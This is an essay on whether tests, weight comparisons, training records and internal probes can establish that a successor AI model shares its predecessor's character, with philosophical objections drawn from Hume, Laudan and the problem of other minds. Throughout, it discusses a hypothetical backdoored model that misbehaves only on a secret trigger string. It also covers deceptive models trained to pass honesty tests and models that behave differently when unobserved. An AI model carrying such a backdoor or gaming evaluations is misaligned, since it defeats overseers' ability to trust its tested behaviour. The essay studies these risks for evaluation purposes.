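Networks with different weights can behave identically, as Glukhov's example of reordered units showed. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU units, which compute max(0, 2x) and max(0, 1 − x). Its output is 3 times the first unit's output plus 4 times the second's. When x is 0.5, the units output 1 and 0.5, so the network outputs 3 + 2 = 5.

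If we swap the units, so that the first computes max(0, 1 − x) and the second max(0, 2x), and swap the multipliers 3 and 4 as well, the output stays the same for every x, because the network adds the same two numbers in a different order. When x is 0.5, for example, the units output 0.5 and 1, and the network outputs 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5. The output also stays the same if the unit that computes max(0, 2x) computes max(0, 4x) instead and its multiplier falls from 3 to 1.5.

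A layer of 1,000 units can be ordered in about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ ways, all of which compute the same function. A researcher who compared the weights of two networks that differ only in this order could find large differences everywhere. A probe that reads only the first unit would also wrongly indicate a change in behavior. That unit is on when x is above 0 in the original network and when x is below 1 in the swapped one, but the two networks give the same output for every input.

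Glukhov concludes from examples like this that a model's structure determines its identity no better than its behavior does. For questions about behavior, though, the symmetries only make the comparison harder. A researcher can undo a pure reordering by matching each unit to the one with the same incoming weights. Separately trained models have no such matching.

Some methods compare models without matching their units. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make variants of each model by altering parts that don't matter for a task, then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other model. The score is 0 if its own variants are always closer and 1 if there is no difference on average. Sun and Toneva tested this on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each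 number from 1 to 10 once. All the networks were at least 96% accurate, but four of the six designs sorted the list and two counted. The sorting designs scored 0.43 on average with each other and 0.01 with the counting designs. The method therefore distinguished between algorithms that gave nearly identical results, which is some evidence that internal comparisons can add to tests.

### Identical weights and proof

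Besides studying mechanisms, a tester can go beyond tests by comparing weight files. If the files are identical, the models are equivalent, and the tester doesn't need to run a prompt or understand any unit. The tester can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Two different files practically never have the same 256-bit fingerprint. A match covers every prompt, including any with M*'s string, but if one copy has a backdoor, so does the other.

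The equivalence holds only if the software runs both copies the same way. Yavuz reran the same small models, processing a different number of inputs together and not reusing stored results. The gap between two answers' scores moved by up to 0.125 in one model and 0.5 in another. A shift of 0.5 would turn a 50-50 choice between two answers into about 62-38. Yavuz used low-precision numbers in these runs, which makes these rounding effects larger.

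A model's settings matter more. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked ten commercial models about moral dilemmas in many formats. With reasoning off, Claude Opus 5's answers depended on which word meant approval, which option came first and how the options were labeled, but at maximum reasoning these effects were all small. The model's underlying opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, moved by only 0.06 on average between the two settings. The settings were therefore not equivalent, though by a looser standard Opus 5 had nearly the same moral views at both.

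Comparing weights is useful for checking that a company still serves the model it advertises, but it can't show that a successor behaves identically, because a successor by definition has new weights. A proof of identical behavior could cover a successor in principle, but producing one for a language model isn't yet feasible.

### Training records

Records of a developer's data, software and random seeds are a different kind of evidence, because they describe how the model was made. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which determines how it behaves on new inputs. If researchers understood this process well, they could infer a good deal about two models' characters from the records of how each was trained. The paper says AI alignment still needs that understanding.

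Training records are already useful against planted differences. After 1,000 clean tests, the suspected supplier in the earlier calculation still had a 40% chance of having hidden a difference. Suppose an independent check of the training records passes every honest supplier and one in a hundred dishonest ones. If this supplier passes, the odds in favor of a match rise from 3:2 to 150:1, and the chance of a hidden difference falls below 1%. The one-in-a-hundred rate is invented, and a real check might be much weaker because a supplier can leave out data.

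Training records are much weaker evidence about accidental differences. The 50 image classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained had the same records apart from the seed, yet their accuracy on pixelated photographs differed by several points. Before the first reports of emergent misalignment, someone who had read the records of the models fine-tuned on bad car advice would probably not have predicted that one would suggest robbing a bank.

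### A small change from a common ancestor

A developer often makes a new version of a model by training the old one a little further, which barely changes most of the weights. This doesn't guarantee that the behavior barely changes too, but in at least one case that can be proved. Many language models rescale their activations just before the last layer to keep their total size within a fixed limit. The last layer then multiplies the activations by each token's weights to get that token's score.

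Suppose a developer changes only the last layer. Subtracting one weight file from the other confirms this, so the earlier activations are identical on every prompt. If the size of the activations is at most 50 and no token's weights have changed by more than 0.001, then no score can change by more than 50 × 0.001 = 0.05. The probability of any next token can then rise or fall by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. A token that had a probability of 0.0001 after some prompt still has at most 0.00011. This limit applies to every prompt and requires no testing, although small changes can still add up over a long response.

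Changes in earlier layers have no comparable limit. If each of 30 later layers could double a difference, a difference of 0.000001 could grow to about 1,000. Real networks usually amplify much less, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case. M* is also a small change from M, since the builder adds only a few units.

Brief further training has also made large differences in practice, as it did for DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code and among the 100 copies of BERT. Common ancestry still helps because the units of the two models correspond, which makes it easier to apply the same probe to both, compare their activations and verify them together.

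### How similar training runs turned out

A developer who has replaced several models by the same method knows something about the next replacement before testing it. Sun and Toneva found evidence that related models work alike. On the John and Mary task, the average similarity score was 0.73 among Pythia models, which differ in size but learned from the same data, 0.92 among GPT-2 models, and 0.13 between the two families. This evidence covers only one narrow task, for which earlier researchers had already found the circuits, and nobody has shown that dispositions such as honesty follow the same pattern.

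One company's experience is a small sample. Suppose six successive replacements all kept their predecessors' character. Even if the seventh is produced by the same process, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 39% (because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05). In practice the process changes, since developers use different data and methods each time. A company could learn more from many small training runs if it had evidence that small models predict large ones in this respect.

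### Which combinations would be convincing

The most convincing case for shared character would combine kinds of evidence that fail in different ways. In one such case, a developer trains the old model further on a modest amount of documented data, and an outside auditor confirms the records. The two models then refuse and deceive at nearly the same rates on samples from each important category, with reasoning on and off. Internal comparisons of matched test and real requests find no sign that the new model treats them differently, and earlier updates made in the same way have held up after release. The records would make a hidden trigger string improbable, the samples would do the same for a broad accidental change, and the internal comparisons and the history of earlier updates would do so for behavior put on for tests.

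Other combinations of evidence add much less than they seem to. A probe that reads activations on the same prompts as the tests can miss whatever those prompts miss, as it did for the models that Jiang and colleagues modified. A dishonest developer who runs the tests, keeps the records and takes the internal readings can falsify them all, so an outsider needs to check at least some of them. For a successor trained from new random weights, evaluators have to rely mainly on samples, records and past experience. They can still be fairly confident about common dispositions, but should be much less confident about rare acts that would be serious even if they happened once.

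Some people would say that all these routes are only more testing. Researchers train probes on responses that someone has labeled, and they accept a circuit because changing it changed some outputs. A company believes that its training method preserves character because it tested the resulting models. In the study by Karvonen and colleagues, running an edited prompt also predicted a model's response better than any internal tool did.

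Internal evidence is largely open to the same doubt as testing. The exceptions are identical weights, formal proof and limits like the one on the last layer, which cover every prompt without relying on test results, but a typical successor meets the conditions for none of them. Internal evidence can be more useful when the models differ, because a researcher who finds a detector like M*'s knows which prompt to try.

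## Whether the argument would also rule out knowing human character

Most people have a friend they know to be honest. They learned this by dealing with her for years, without inspecting her brain, and they also know that she is much the same person as last year. Testers have similar evidence about a model and its successor, so a defender of testing can object that the argument against it also seems to threaten what we know about the friend.

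1. We know that our friend is honest and that her character has not changed much since last year.
2. Our evidence is a finite number of things she has said and done.
3. If finitely many observations of behavior can never establish a character, then we don't know these things about her.
4. Therefore, finitely many observations of behavior can sometimes establish a character.

A human M* would be a woman who does everything our friend would do until someone reads her a certain string of 40 letters and digits, after which she starts to lie. Nobody has read our friend that string, so everything our friend has done also fits this description. If the argument against testing implies that we don't know our friend is honest, one of its steps must be wrong, even if nobody can say which.

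The objection depends heavily on the claim that we do know people's characters. Gilbert Ryle took this for granted in *The Concept of Mind*, writing that employers, magistrates, parents and friends already know well enough how to settle their daily questions about people. In *Elusive Knowledge* (1996), David Lewis gave a reason for starting from everyday knowledge. He called it a Moorean fact, after G. E. Moore, that we know a lot, meaning that we know this fact better than we know the premises of any argument against it.

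One reply to *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises a similar objection about hardware. It argues that nobody lives long enough to test a chip on every pair of numbers it might divide, so the skeptics' argument would also rule out a reliable division circuit. This example shouldn't trouble the skeptics, because their argument applies only to testing, and Intel turned to formal verification, which relies on proof, after a faulty division circuit led to a $475 million recall in 1994. The friend is a harder case for them because nobody has a proof about her.

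### Skeptics who accept the result

A skeptic can answer that we don't know our friend's character either. David Hume gave the classic argument for this kind of answer in the 18th century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* sets it out. Bread has always nourished us, so we expect the next loaf to do the same. Logic alone can't justify this expectation, because we can suppose without contradiction that the next loaf will be poisonous. Experience can't justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that people make such inferences out of habit. A skeptic can say that we likewise expect our friends to be honest because we are used to their honesty.

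Many institutions seem to operate as if the skeptic were right. Companies hire outside auditors even when their accountants have excellent records. Arvan argues in Scientific American that we can get adequately aligned behavior from AI only the way we get it from people, through police, military and social practices that encourage good behavior and deter bad. If he is right, societies function without being sure of anyone's character.

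Kim Philby is a good example for the skeptic. Soviet intelligence recruited him in 1934, and he joined the British secret service, MI6, during the Second World War. He ran its section for countering Soviet espionage and later represented MI6 in Washington. He fled to Moscow in 1963. Some of the colleagues who had trusted him were experts in detecting spies, but nearly everything they had seen him do was consistent with his being either a loyal officer or a Soviet agent pretending to be one.

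Years of good conduct can be very weak evidence about someone like Philby. Suppose one officer in 1,000 is a double agent, and double agents are skilled enough to be as likely as loyal officers to have a spotless record. Then the chance that an officer with a spotless record is a double agent is still one in 1,000. It is reasonable to be 99.9% confident that the officer is loyal, but all of that confidence comes from knowing that double agents are rare.

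However, someone who thinks that finite evidence never gives us knowledge of character can't consistently cite Philby, because on that view we don't know that he was disloyal. We do know this, and from finite evidence. Decoded Soviet messages led investigators to his associate Donald Maclean, whose flight in 1951 drew suspicion to Philby. In 1962 a woman he had tried to recruit in the 1930s came forward.

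Doubts like Hume's are also different from doubts about Philby. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* separates a "thin" problem, that we are sometimes wrong about what another person thinks or feels, from a "thick" one, that everyone else might be an automaton with no mind. Philby's colleagues had a thin problem, and so does a customer who wonders whether a new model will deceive people. Both could look for more evidence. Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, including the prediction that a bridge will hold, so it gives a skeptic no special reason to distrust AI models.

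### Knowledge without proof

Fallibilists hold that we can know something even though our evidence doesn't guarantee that it is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallibilism* (2005), most philosophers who study knowledge are fallibilists, and they tend not to be skeptics. Leite's *Fallibilism* gives the example of knowing who the president is. Our evidence usually doesn't rule out that the president died in the past five minutes, but it would be strange to say that we therefore don't know who the president is.

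On this view, step 3 of the objection is true only if "establish" means "give us knowledge". If it means "prove", we can know that our friend is honest even if finite observation cannot establish it. The skeptics' argument about M* then shows only that tests cannot prove two models equivalent.

A fallibilist still has to say which possibilities we may leave open. J. L. Austin discussed someone who identifies a goldfinch by its red head and is told that this isn't enough, because plenty of other birds have red heads. That objection is fair, since those birds are real alternatives. But Austin also wrote, in a passage quoted on Oxford University Press's blog, "Enough is enough: it doesn't mean everything." Lewis's definition of knowledge, as Lihoreau quotes it, requires our evidence to eliminate every possibility in which we are wrong, except those we are "properly ignoring".

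We can properly ignore the possibility that our friend has a secret string. We can probably ignore it for a model whose developer has no motive to plant one. But a buyer with reason to suspect the supplier can't ignore it, so two buyers could have identical test results while only one of them knows that the new model is safe. So fallibilism doesn't make testing sufficient in general.

Leite considers the lottery problem arguably the most important one facing fallibilism. Suppose someone holds one of a million tickets in a fair lottery whose result nobody has announced. It seems wrong to say they know their ticket has lost, although the chance of a mistake is only one in a million. Yet people claim to know things on less reliable evidence, such as a newspaper report. A buyer whose only evidence is that 999 in 1,000 models of this kind have turned out fine is in much the same position as the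 ticket holder.

One way to avoid the problem is to replace the concern with knowledge by a concern with strong inductive support, as the philosopher of science John Norton recommends in *Inductive Fallibilism*. A buyer can then ask how probable a hidden difference is and how much harm it could do, which are the questions that matter for the purchase anyway. But Norton acknowledges in *Epistemic Fallibilism* that the most troubling cases are those in which the evidence strongly supports something false, as MI6's evidence about Philby did.

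### Laudan's reply to Quine

In the 1950s the American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that we can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, if we change enough of our other beliefs. For instance, when an observation contradicts a theory, we can say that we were hallucinating. Laudan, in *Demystifying Underdetermination*, replies that this confuses what is logically possible with what is reasonable, and that nobody has shown it would be rational to save a theory this way.

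Laudan distinguishes three claims that people often run together:

- For any finite body of evidence, many conflicting theories logically imply it.
- For any theory, at least one rival has equally good support from the evidence.
- Every theory has as much support from the evidence as any of its rivals.

He accepts that many theories imply the same evidence, leaves open whether every theory has an equally well-supported rival, and rejects the claim that all rivals have equal support. If every emerald so far has been green, "all emeralds are grue" may be hard to exclude, but "all emeralds are red" is not. Similarly, 1,000 refusals don't exclude M*, but they do exclude a successor that complies with half of all dangerous requests. The view that we can learn nothing about a model's character from tests depends on all rivals having equal support, and the existence of M* doesn't show that they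 do.

A theory can imply the evidence without being supported by it. As Laudan notes, the philosopher Karl Popper held that evidence tests a theory that predicted it, but not one devised afterward to fit it. Critics who look at a list of test prompts and then describe an M* whose string isn't on the list have devised a theory of the second kind. Laudan also points out that, for Bayesians, two theories that start with different probabilities still have different probabilities after the same successes. Likewise, clean tests left the odds between M and M* unchanged in the earlier calculation.

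Evidence can decide between two theories without ruling out every other theory. Newton's theory predicted that the Earth bulges at the equator, whereas followers of Descartes expected it to be a perfect sphere or stretched toward the poles. In the 18th century the Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Lapland and Peru to measure the planet's shape. They found the bulge, and even scientists who had favored Descartes accepted the result. Laudan doesn't say that this proved Newton right.

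He gives another example that is less encouraging for testers. The positions of the planets in the sky can't settle the choice between Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the center, and Copernicus's, with the sun at the center, if the only rule is to fit those positions. More observations of the same sort don't help, but other sorts of evidence do. Similarly, responses to prompts without the string can't settle the choice between M and M*, however many we collect.

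Laudan's reply has two weaknesses for AI models. First, he counts a theory as reasonable to hold if the reasons for it are at least as strong as the reasons for its known rivals. This is a sensible rule for choosing between theories of the solar system, but the most dangerous difference between two models may be one that nobody has thought of. Second, giving M* a lower starting probability requires a reason, and a buyer who distrusts the supplier doesn't have one. Philosophers also disagree about the wider argument. In *Underdetermination undeterred*, Potter (1996) argues that a later attack on underdetermination by Laudan and Jarrett Leplin fails.

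### Whether people are relevantly different

A third reply to the objection is that we do know our friend is honest, but this tells us little about models. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Remmelt argues that humans share billions of years of evolutionary history, which gives them a much stronger basis for alignment with each other than with AI. Our friend also grew up among other people and learned what they expect. Nobody built her, so nobody had a chance to plant a trigger. These facts limit what her character could be, even before we observe her behavior.

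Philosophers have used similar reasoning to explain how we know that other people have minds at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill argued by analogy that other people probably have feelings, because they have bodies like mine and act as I do when I have feelings. Alec Hyslop, who defends a version of this argument, warns that it must not assume that like effects have like causes, because different causes can produce similar behavior. He relies instead on the principle that like causes have like effects. If the state of my body produces my thoughts, then a similar state in someone else's body should produce similar thoughts.

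Hyslop's principle supports the case for seeking evidence from inside the models. Part of our confidence in our friend comes from knowing that she has a human brain. This is knowledge of a mechanism, although it is very rough and we have it without examining her brain. Someone who had only read transcripts of her conversations, without knowing whether a person or a program produced them, would have much less reason to expect her honesty to continue in new situations. Step 2 of the objection is therefore incomplete, since our evidence about her includes more than what she has said and done.

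But most of our background knowledge about people didn't come from studying brains. Long before people knew what a brain does, they judged character by watching many other people, which is more like testing many earlier models. Robert Pargetter argues that we can justify our belief in other minds simply because it best explains behavior, while Andrew Melnyk replies that this evidence is too weak without what we know from our own case. The debate hasn't produced an agreed answer that we could apply to models. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry said that belief in other minds was almost universal but that no proposed justification had majority support.

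We can also learn less about a particular person from shared biology and upbringing than the third reply suggests. Honest people and liars have the same kind of brain and often went to the same schools. Philby went to Westminster School and Cambridge, and his background made colleagues more willing to trust him. Even when identical twins are raised together, their scores on personality questionnaires typically correlate at only about 0.5. Our background knowledge makes it very unlikely that a random string would change how our friend behaves, but we still have to observe her to learn whether she is honest.

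Models can also share a background, often more closely than people do, since a developer can train two models on the same data with the same software. Yet the copies of BERT that D'Amour's team trained in this way, with different random seeds, differed in how strongly they relied on gender stereotypes. Similar causes have similar effects only if they are alike in everything that affects the outcome, including the random seed.

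The third reply is stronger on change over time. We expect a friend to be much the same as she was last year because her brain has changed only gradually. A successor model trained from new random weights is more like a new employee who went to the same school as the last one, and no manager would claim to know the new employee's character from the old one's record. A model with only a little further training is closer to the friend, although a few steps of further training have sometimes changed a model a great deal.

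### What past conduct predicts

Some philosophers think we know less about our friends than the objection assumes. Gilbert Harman and John Doris, known as situationists, argued around 2000 that conduct often depends more on details of the situation than on general traits such as honesty. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. The average correlation between any two tests was about 0.23, so a child who cheated in one setting was only somewhat more likely to cheat in another.

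Doris accepts that people behave fairly consistently when the same kind of situation comes up again. If he is right, we may know that a friend is honest with us about money without knowing whether she would be honest with a tax inspector. Similarly, two models can match on one kind of prompt and differ on another.

Many observations of a person predict their average conduct better than they predict any single act. If every pair of honesty tests has a correlation of 0.23, a child's average over nine tests has a correlation of about 0.73 with the average over nine others. Its correlation with any one new test is only about 0.41, and no number of earlier tests can raise this above √0.23, about 0.48. A long record is therefore good evidence of how honest someone usually is, but much weaker evidence of whether they will lie on the one occasion when it matters most.

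In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Among those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who believed they were late. To see whether being late made the difference for a particular student, the researchers would have had to send that student past the man again with no memory of the first time. Researchers can repeat a test this way with a model, but not with a person.

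### Where models are easier to know

A tester can save a conversation just before the model has to decide something, change one detail, and run it again. In one run the model might read that an auditor will check the accounts, and in the other that nobody will. If it steals only when nobody will check, the tester has learned something about this model that no employer could learn about an employee. A model without saved notes doesn't remember earlier runs, so earlier tests don't affect later ones.

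Because a model can be copied exactly, testers can run tests on it that would be cruel or dangerous to run on a person. Finding out whether a friend would betray someone under threat requires threatening the friend. With a model, a tester can put one copy in a simulated version of that situation without affecting the copies that customers use.

A tester can also check whether a model has changed by comparing its weight file, software and settings with last year's, but no comparable check exists for a friend. Researchers can read the model's weights, though they understand only a small part of what the weights do, whereas nobody can yet record the connections in a living person's brain.

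Testers can also observe a model far more often than we can observe a friend. Suppose that over ten years our friend has had 30 chances a year to tell a convenient lie that we would later have discovered, and has never told one. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that she lies on fewer than about 1% of such occasions. If a tester runs 3 million suitable prompts without finding a lie, the corresponding limit for the model is one in a million. However, that limit covers only the kinds of situation that the prompts represent, and ten years of friendship may include a greater variety.

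### Where models are harder to know

Hyslop's warning about similar behavior applies to language models. They learned to write from human text, so a model's apology reads like a person's but may come from a very different process. A friend who admits a mistake usually risks embarrassment or blame, so her admission is good evidence that she is honest, but nobody knows whether a model risks anything by admitting one.

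Our sense of which traits go together can also mislead us. After Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on bad car advice, it recommended robbing a bank. We wouldn't expect that of a mechanic who gives bad advice about brakes, so an experienced judge of people would probably not have thought to test for it.

Friends rarely change overnight, and when one does, after a brain injury for example, people quickly learn to stop relying on what they knew about her before. A company can replace a model in a day, and customers who relied on the old one have to start collecting evidence again. A friend who starts lying harms the few people who trust her, but a new model reaches all its users at about the same time, so a fault in it can affect millions of them before anyone has a long record of its behavior.

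Training makes some test results much less informative than similar evidence about a person. Suppose an honest model passes a certain honesty test 99% of the time and a deceptive one passes it 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is honest by about ten. If the developer trains models on similar tests until a deceptive one also passes 95% of the time, a pass raises the odds by only about 4%. People prepare for tests too, but a coach cannot adjust a person's brain until they give the right answers. A developer can protect a test by keeping it and anything like it out of training.
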